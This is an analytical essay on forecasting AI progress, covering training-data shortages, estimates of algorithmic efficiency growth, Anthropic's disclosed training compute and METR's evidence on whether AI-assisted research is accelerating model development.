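Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. Even if all of this were as useful as text, it would only multiply the raw supply of tokens by about four, enough for training datasets to double annually for two more years. Models learn something about language from other media, but a second of video is unlikely to teach as much about reasoning as 30 tokens of a good textbook. Code is a better-tested substitute for text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python programs without lowering its average score on language tasks. Private messages and social media would add about a year and a half, if privacy law and competition between platforms allowed developers to use them.

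Paying people to write can't match the web for quantity. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts makes more sense where a small amount of data helps a lot, such as worked solutions in a field that the web barely covers. At the same typing speed, 170 people could write a billion tokens in a working year, although experts will be much slower because they need time to think.

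Many experts may be more useful designing practice tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). A good task lets a model produce its own training data, because a program can check which attempts succeeded. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic geometry problems alone. RL tasks replace human text differently from rewrites, because they can raise capability without lowering pretraining loss, as happened between GPT-4o and o3.

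If an engineer needs a day to build and check one RL task, 100,000 tasks would take 400 working years, which a company that spends billions on chips can afford. Finding a reliable test of success is harder. In software, a developer can delete part of a working program, ask the model to restore it, and run the program's existing tests. A research plan or a business strategy can't be checked this way. The supply of RL tasks is therefore likely to keep growing in mathematics and code, while models' judgement still depends heavily on what people have written.

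### What a shortage would do to the date

The effect of a data shortage on a forecast depends on how well substitutes for the missing data work. Suppose developers reach the data limit at the end of 2027, compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and the time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute, as measured by the pretraining loss.

With a hard limit on training data, the developer can only enlarge the model. Progress falls to 88% of its old rate in the first year, 66% in the second and 47% in the third, and total progress after the limit is reached never exceeds what the old rate would have produced in 2.9 years. With gradual substitution, the supply of useful text, counting substitutes, might grow by 40% a year instead of doubling. Progress then falls to 97% of its old rate in the first year and 86% in the third, and eventually to about half. The table gives the years from the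 end of 2026, starting from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Assumption about data | 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 33,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Gradual substitution | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Hard limit | 2.3 | 4.9 | never |

At the fast pace, the nearer milestone arrives before the shortage has much effect. At the slow pace, the hard limit stops the horizon at about 1,700 hours, just short of the 2,000-hour threshold. If the limit arrived one year later, the horizon would reach the threshold after 5.2 years.

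The hard-limit row is too pessimistic as a forecast because it assumes no gains from RL or from methods that learn more from the same text. Gradual substitution fits the experiments best. A gain as large as the one Kim and colleagues measured would by itself provide almost four years of 1.4-fold annual growth, if it carried over to frontier models and developers could afford the compute. A possible data shortage is therefore a weak reason to expect a slowdown before 2029, but a better reason to doubt forecasts that extend today's rate through the 2030s.

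## How fast algorithms make compute go further

A developer who can't get more chips or fresh text can still improve a model by getting more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which new methods cut the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a developer needed 10²⁵ operations to reach some test score in 2024 and needs only 10²⁴ in 2026, efficiency has risen tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. These methods include the design of the network, the way training adjusts its parameters, and usually the choice of training text.

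Measured in doublings per year, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year (2 doublings) and efficiency grows threefold (1.58 doublings), effective compute doubles 3.58 times a year, which is 12-fold growth. If compute growth then drops to 1.5-fold a year (0.58 doublings) while efficiency keeps tripling, effective compute still doubles 2.17 times a year. The growth rate of compute has fallen by 71%, but that of effective compute has fallen by only 39%. A forecaster who expects a compute slowdown therefore needs to know how fast efficiency grows and whether it would keep growing at that rate.

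### Three estimates

Researchers usually work out how much of the improvement in models is due to compute, and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that capital and labour don't account for. Any error in the compute figures, or in the assumed return to compute, ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

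Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 models, from a period running from 2012 to 2023, on standard tests of predicting text. They added time, t, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A/N^α)·exp(−at) + (B/D^β)·exp(−bt)

Here a and b are the rates at which better methods shrink the penalties for finite model size and finite data. A parameter becomes more useful at the rate a/α and a token at the rate b/β. Compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms increase effective compute at the sum of these two rates. The best estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period.

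Whitfill and colleagues worked backwards from METR's time horizon. If the horizon grows γ times as fast as effective compute, then

growth of algorithms = (growth of horizon ÷ γ) − growth of compute

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. With the paper's γ of 0.454, this requires effective compute to grow by 1.19 / 0.454 = 2.62 a year. Physical compute grows fourfold a year, which accounts for 1.39. Algorithmic efficiency must therefore grow by the remaining 1.23, or 3.4-fold a year. The paper's data give 3.5-fold.

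*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a model's score, S, on a scale that combines many tests:

S = k·ln F + b

F is training compute, b is the quality of the algorithms, and k is the gain from more compute. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training method. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying F by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

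| Estimate | Performance measured by | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon on software tasks | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score on many tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |

### Why the estimates differ

The ranges overlap so much that the underlying rate could be the same, but there is good reason to expect the estimates to differ. Ho's team measured only pretraining, while the other two measures also include gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. One estimate is that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Spread over the six years of METR's original trend, that gain multiplies the yearly rate by about 1.5, enough to raise Ho's 2.7 to 4.

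The result also depends heavily on the assumed return to compute, because both of the newer methods divide by it. In *Rosetta Stone*, the Llama 2 models give a return (k) of 0.20 and a fourfold annual gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. *Rosetta Stone* has no explanation for the difference. Whitfill's formula is just as sensitive to its return to compute, γ. With METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula implies that efficiency is growing 30- to 40-fold a year, but it is more likely that γ has changed.

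The estimate also depends on which models are included. *Rosetta Stone* gets its sixfold figure from the models with the highest scores, and a ninefold figure from the models with the best algorithms for their size. In Ho's data, newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and design. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the 22,000-fold total by a factor of about ten, which would lower the annual rate to roughly 2.4-fold.

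Threefold a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grew in pretraining up to 2023. For training as a whole since then, sixfold a year is a better guess, though threefold or tenfold is also plausible.

### Gains that grow with scale

All three estimates are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho's team doubted this, partly because no comparison in their data showed a gain close to 22,000-fold.

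In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain by measuring the individual improvements behind it. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the transformer design itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers displaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

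Training transformers and LSTMs at several sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4 nats, and 29 times less to bring it down to 2.5 nats. The improvements made to transformers after 2017, however, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

Gundlach's team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers increases compute efficiency by a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Hoffmann's adds a factor of 3.7, and all other changes add a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of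 10¹⁶ operations, the same decade of progress might increase efficiency only 20-fold.

The figure of 352 rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs carefully, so better settings might narrow the gap. But even when the team raised or lowered the difference between the curves' exponents by a quarter, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. The analysis leaves out everything after 2023, including reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependence as only weak evidence that past rates are a bad guide to future ones.

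### If compute slows, do algorithms slow too?

An algorithm's advantage can grow without any new inventions if it depends on scale. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with an old method and as C^(−q) with a new one, and q is larger than p, the new method's advantage grows as C^(1 − p/q). Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies an exponent of about 0.35. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the advantage would grow by 15% a year, and if compute stayed constant, the advantage would too.

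The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. The modern transformers in this calculation are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

A forecaster can easily count the same efficiency gain twice. A scaling law fitted to transformers already includes their growing advantage over LSTMs, which is part of why the curve is so steep. If the forecaster adds an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs and then uses the transformer curve, the forecast counts that advantage again.

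Suppose that efficiency triples each year while compute grows fourfold, and that growing scale contributes a factor of 1.6 to the efficiency gain and new inventions contribute the other factor of 1.86. The table shows what happens if compute growth immediately falls to 1.5-fold a year, under three views of how closely algorithmic progress depends on compute. The last column assumes that the horizon grows in proportion to effective compute, and gives the time for seven doublings of the horizon, which take 2.1 years at the current pace.

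| Efficiency growth after the slowdown | Gain per year | Doublings of effective compute per year | Years to seven horizon doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3-fold | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Only the part due to scale slows | 2.1-fold | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Falls in proportion to compute growth | 1.4-fold | 1.0 | 7.2 |

The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule that algorithmic progress comes entirely from experiments that need compute. Gundlach's team add another reason to take this rule seriously. Researchers normally try an idea in small runs first, and a method that helps only at large scale may look mediocre or even harmful in those runs. A developer with less compute might never discover that it works.

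Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that rising compute inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, but argues that the inflation is small if companies measure progress often. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ operations. If matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5-fold.

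On a logarithmic scale, the corrected rate is about a quarter lower. The correction is smaller still if the company compares models every few months, because compute has less time to grow between when a method is discovered and when its benefit is measured. Older methods that both models use drop out of the calculation. Over a decade, the distortion can be very large. If a method saves 10% of compute when researchers discover it and 75% after a thousandfold increase in scale, a company that compares models over the whole period will credit the inventors with the full 75%.

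Davidson argues convincingly that a company's own figures are biased if it measures this way, but Davidson is only guessing that companies do. The argument gives less support to forecasts based on the published estimates, which mostly cover several years. Methods whose benefits appear only in large runs also remain hard to discover. Companies made their frequent comparisons while their researchers had more compute for experiments every year, and researchers might find new methods more slowly without that growth. Davidson wants companies to publish the results of downscaled runs, which would at least show how large the bias is.

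### Better text or better models

Ho's method can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's and ending with that of OLMo 2, an open model, and a public collection of text from that year. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss would have been a poor measure for models trained on different texts.

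At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in model recipes to 3.7 times as much. These gains were mostly independent. A formula that added the effects of model recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so developers didn't need the newest recipe to benefit from the newest data. If the two factors multiply, the total gain is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than Ho's estimate, as one would expect if many gains grow with scale.

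The 2019 training dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

These runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10²⁶, and Patel and Han give several reasons to expect a different split at the frontier. A small model can absorb far less than a large one, so filtering out bad text helps it a lot. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a frontier developer would have to train on the same text many times. Much research on model design also aims to keep very large runs stable and affordable, and an invention that prevents a run on 100,000 chips from failing may be indispensable at 10²⁶ operations even though it is useless at 10¹⁹.

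Other evidence suggests that the gain from better data shrinks with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the best new one did considerably better. The 12-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to the next frontier model. It does show that "algorithmic progress" may consist largely of choosing better text, and the gains from repeatedly filtering the same web data are limited.

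### Frontier models with less than 10²⁶ operations

In December, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included some models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN mentions a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

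Outsiders often estimate a model's training compute from its price, its speed or its developer's chips, and use that to judge how capable the model should be. The disclosure is a chance to check such estimates. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ low-precision operations. Nesov now thinks some of them probably took fewer than 10²⁶, which would make the guess more than three times too high for those models.

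For a single model, an error of this size matters less than it might seem. A threefold difference in compute changes a model's score on the *Rosetta Stone* scale by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 points. At the frontier's long-run rate of 0.55 points a year, that is about four months of progress. A tenfold difference equals a little over eight months.

Comparing companies by compute is riskier, because a model that used less compute can be better. If every company had the same methods, a model that used a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used for Grok 4 in 2025 would be about six months behind it. But some 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic's methods must have been at least five times as compute-efficient as those behind Grok 4. Part of that advantage may come from a difference between the two companies rather than from a year of progress.

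How overestimating compute affects estimated growth rates depends on when the error began. If outsiders have always overestimated compute threefold, the error doesn't change their estimates of how fast compute or efficiency grew. But if they began overestimating it only in the past year, they attributed to compute a threefold gain that came from algorithms, and a measured sixfold gain in efficiency should have been 18-fold.

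Slower growth in compute would make some high estimates of what algorithms contribute easier to believe. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms supply perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and supplies the rest, a 60% share requires efficiency to grow eightfold a year, and an 80% share requires 256-fold growth, which is hard to believe. If the compute behind a typical frontier model only doubles each year, an 80% share requires 16-fold growth, which is high but not absurd.

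A statement about "most" models leaves room for much larger ones, so an estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* that Mythos was big enough to make good use of 10²⁷ operations could still be right. A smaller model may also get some of its ability from a larger one through distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. The new model can then need little training compute, but only because the stronger model, which needed much more, already exists. *Rosetta Stone* leaves distilled models out of its estimate for this reason, and Nesov suspects that at least one version of Opus 4 learned from Mythos.

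McCandlish takes the disclosure as evidence that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes on more of the research. Anthropic now recommends that laws aimed at large AI developers cover models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, because a threshold of 10²⁶ misses some capable models.

The Claude models are also evidence against the strictest reading of Gundlach's results, in which efficiency can't improve unless each training run is larger than the last. They are weaker evidence that progress would continue through a general shortage of compute, because Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year while it developed them. Its researchers could therefore run more and more experiments, including large ones, to find the methods that made the final runs efficient.

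## Whether AI research done by AI changes the rate

Gains in algorithmic efficiency come from research, and AI now does a growing part of it. A better model can help its developer build the next one sooner. This feedback could make progress keep accelerating, or it could only prevent a slowdown. The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

### The research-output equation

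The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for experiments can describe research effort in general:

growth rate of A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, S is research effort (the combined work of researchers and experiments), and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is normally below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

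With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, each doubling of efficiency (A) cuts its growth rate by 43% if effort stays fixed. If effort doubles every year, efficiency growth settles at λ/β = 0.75 doublings a year, which multiplies efficiency by 1.7 annually.

If AI does the research, a new method that halves the compute needed to run a model lets the developer run twice as many copies on the same chips. If research effort therefore rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases over time only if λ/β exceeds 1. The table shows the effect when efficiency starts out tripling each year, λ is 0.6, and the number of chips stays fixed.

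| λ/β | First doubling of A | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8.1 months | 28 months | 13.7 years |
| 1 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 7.1 months | 2.0 months | 3.4 years |

With a ratio of 1.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into 4.6 years. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the equation must fail before then. With a ratio of 0.75, growth slows over time but is still far faster than it would be without AI. With the same β and fixed human effort, ten doublings would take almost 300 years.

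Researchers don't know whether the ratio is above or below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues that allow a ratio above 1, but calls the evidence imperfect and mixed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* restates the condition in terms companies can measure. Growth sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If the index rises 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.3 times as productive each year, while a 15% gain would make it seven times as productive. The paper concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration but was getting stronger.

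### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published the most detailed evidence so far on 5 November 2026. For eleven weeks from mid-August, its researchers studied Anthropic's benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training metrics, use of compute and staffing. They also saw employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They didn't try the unreleased models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free tokens and access to models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

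Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could plot unreleased models alongside released ones. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The distance between two models on the index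 depends partly on the curve the analyst chooses, which is the weakness Lewis found.

The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are added. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) presents a version of METR's graph, redrawn by an AI model, with a sudden jump when Mythos arrived and a steeper line afterwards. That version fits well, and its slope increases by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7.

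| Way of analysing the scores | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos plus a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.6 to 1.7 |

A speed-up of some size is likely, but at 1.1 there would be hardly anything to explain.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the total speed-up is twofold, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and it confidently rules out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the causes. According to dprkay, one of the 11 researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor, and another put it among the two biggest. A third researcher preferred a non-AI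 explanation that Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions affect the 80% figure most, because outsiders can argue about the slope of the AECI graph but can't see METR's reasons for attributing most of the change to AI.

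Anthropic's own estimate was similar, although it drew on much the same data. Its public August risk report put AI's speedup of research at less than a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

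### From a twofold pace to a tenfold researcher

Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

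Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how such gains could coexist with only a doubling of the pace. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows by 1.39 + 1.79 = 3.18 in natural logarithms. Doubling that to 6.36 without faster compute growth requires algorithms to contribute 4.97, or 2.8 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

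Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research effort grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra allows for this and estimates a labour gain of perhaps tenfold today, close to the 12-fold gain from the polls.

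The agreement means less than it appears to, partly because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's use of the square also assumes that labour accounts for half of research effort. If it accounted for a third, she would have to use the cube, which gives 8- to 27-fold. Finally, the calculation assumes that AI caused the speed-up, so it can't be used as evidence that AI did.

Even a tenfold gain in research productivity doesn't clearly meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. AECI has lately risen by about 29 points a year on the trend line dprkay cites. If AI went from giving researchers no help to multiplying their productivity tenfold over that year, each point raised productivity by about 8%, roughly half of the 15% required. If AI was already helping in October 2025, the gain per point was smaller. This comparison is rough, because the two indices are not identical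 and the return could have been higher in the last few months than over the whole year.

### A late gain from reinforcement learning?

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up, but suspects that this was a late version of the gain OpenAI got from large-scale RL in 2024. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of that earlier gain, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has had one doubling.

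If Anthropic gained from RL late, as nostalgebraist proposes, its scores would look like OpenAI's, which kept rising faster for a long time after 2024. Mowshowitz makes the common reply that the unreleased models continue the steep line, which rules out a single jump with Mythos but not a sustained speed-up of this kind.

Pretraining losses are a better test, because RL happens after pretraining and can't lower a base model's loss. Anthropic's loss also fell roughly 50% faster in 2026, on a cautious reading, and METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the wider speed-up. Something besides RL must therefore have improved, so RL alone can't explain the speed-up, as the purest version of nostalgebraist's explanation would have it. But the improvement in pretraining could have come from new staff or a few good ideas instead of from AI.

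Anthropic also had some gains from RL well before late 2025. In the scores that Kaplan published, Claude Sonnet's gain at constant loss was about half as large as OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic seems to have gained less from RL in that period, so it could still have had a burst of gains from it later.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree less about 2025 than about 2026, since both think factors other than AI assistance mattered at first. For METR's account to be right, AI assistance must have taken over just as those factors faded, without leaving an obvious dip in the scores. That is possible, but a single lasting cause would be simpler. However, METR's team saw the redacted evidence and nostalgebraist didn't. Cotra says AI is probably the large majority of the reason the pace is *still* fast, which is a narrower claim than that AI started the speed-up.

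A late RL gain probably explains much of the original break, and AI assistance probably explains a substantial part of why the pace held. From the public evidence alone, putting AI's share at half is as defensible as putting it at 80%, particularly since Tadepalli's allowance for additional experiments already brings it below half.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If the pace depends on scaling up RL, it should start to fall, because RL's share of training compute may already be too high to double again, as dprkay notes. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should rise further as models improve. dprkay guesses that Anthropic sped up by about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two times only recently. That would favour AI assistance as the cause, but the error bars are too wide to tell.

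### Scarce compute for experiments

The research-output equation combines researchers and experiments into a single quantity, S. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu model this with a standard formula for combining two inputs:

S = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, extra labour adds nothing without extra compute. When σ is above 1, a developer can always make up for missing compute with enough labour, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming the two have equal weight.

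| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is above 1, an explosion in algorithmic efficiency requires the usual condition, λ/β > 1. When σ is exactly 1, λ/β must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

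One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. Comparing how much the companies shifted towards compute with how much the relative price changed gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

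They then repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

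Neither estimate should carry much weight. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run, which the second analysis depends on. They acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the proportion changed.

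Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of the compute objection. Progress roughly doubled, mostly because of extra labour, while compute grew no faster than before. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights, extra labour could at most double research effort, which is less than the 2.8-fold rise in algorithmic progress calculated above. The inference depends on AI having caused most of the speed-up and on growth in compute for experiments not having accelerated. Tadepalli disputes the second assumption.

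A milder bottleneck could still appear later. If σ stays at 0.5 but compute has a weight of only 0.2, ten times the labour raises research effort 3.6-fold, enough to account for the recent speed-up if λ is close to 1. Unlimited labour, however, raises it only fivefold. Anthropic could be most of the way to such a ceiling without yet having noticed much effect from it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Methods that help only in larger training runs would impose a further limit if compute stopped growing.

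### Steps that have to wait

Some research steps have to happen in order. Suppose a team spends six weeks designing and coding an improvement and another six weeks training a model to see whether it works, and needs the result before it can choose the next step. If AI makes the design and coding ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 12 weeks to 6.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. Even if AI does that work instantly, the cycle still takes the six weeks needed for training.

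A developer can get around part of this by running several experiments at once or learning from smaller ones, but parallel work has its own diminishing returns. With λ = 0.6, ten times as many researchers speed up progress only fourfold. Cotra emphasises that a tenfold labour gain is like each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, which is different from having a team ten times larger. AI systems can supply some of this extra speed because they write code faster than people do, but thinking faster doesn't make a training run on a given set of chips finish sooner.

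One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. People's time was the scarce input in this kind of work, so AI could help a great deal. A new approach to pretraining involves more waiting, because the developer can confirm it only with a long run. The next doubling of research speed could therefore be harder to achieve than the last, even with no shortage of chips.

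### Weak research judgement

AI systems also have to choose experiments worth running. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a lack of research taste as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck. METR's researchers found that none of the models' designs for new capability tests were useful, which suggests that the models do lack research taste.

AI with weak judgement could still greatly speed up research at Anthropic, where people can choose the ideas and leave AI to carry them out. METR mostly describes AI as an assistant to human researchers, according to Brinsa, although staff had begun to see it work more independently on parts of model training.

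The work that only people can do limits how much research can speed up. If people must do a tenth of the work themselves, and the rest can't proceed without it, research can speed up at most tenfold, however fast AI does everything else. To double that limit, the developer has to halve the human share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two effects of better technology: more AI research from each unit of compute, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of a model with poor judgement adds research but doesn't reduce the share of tasks that need people.

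Developers can partly compensate for poor judgement by trying more ideas. A researcher whose ideas work one time in 20 needs 20 tests on average to find a success, while one whose ideas work one time in five needs five. The weaker researcher uses four times as much compute for the same result, so poor judgement matters much more when compute is scarce than when experiments need little of it.

### Earlier automation and lasting acceleration

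I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* disagrees, because even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute.

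For progress to keep accelerating, improvements have to pass through three stages, each of which corresponds to part of the equations above.

| Stage | Where it enters the equations | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labour | How fast L rises with A | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour produces more research effort | σ and the weight on compute | Stronger, but a compute bottleneck is still plausible |
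| More effort produces better models | λ/β | Slightly stronger |

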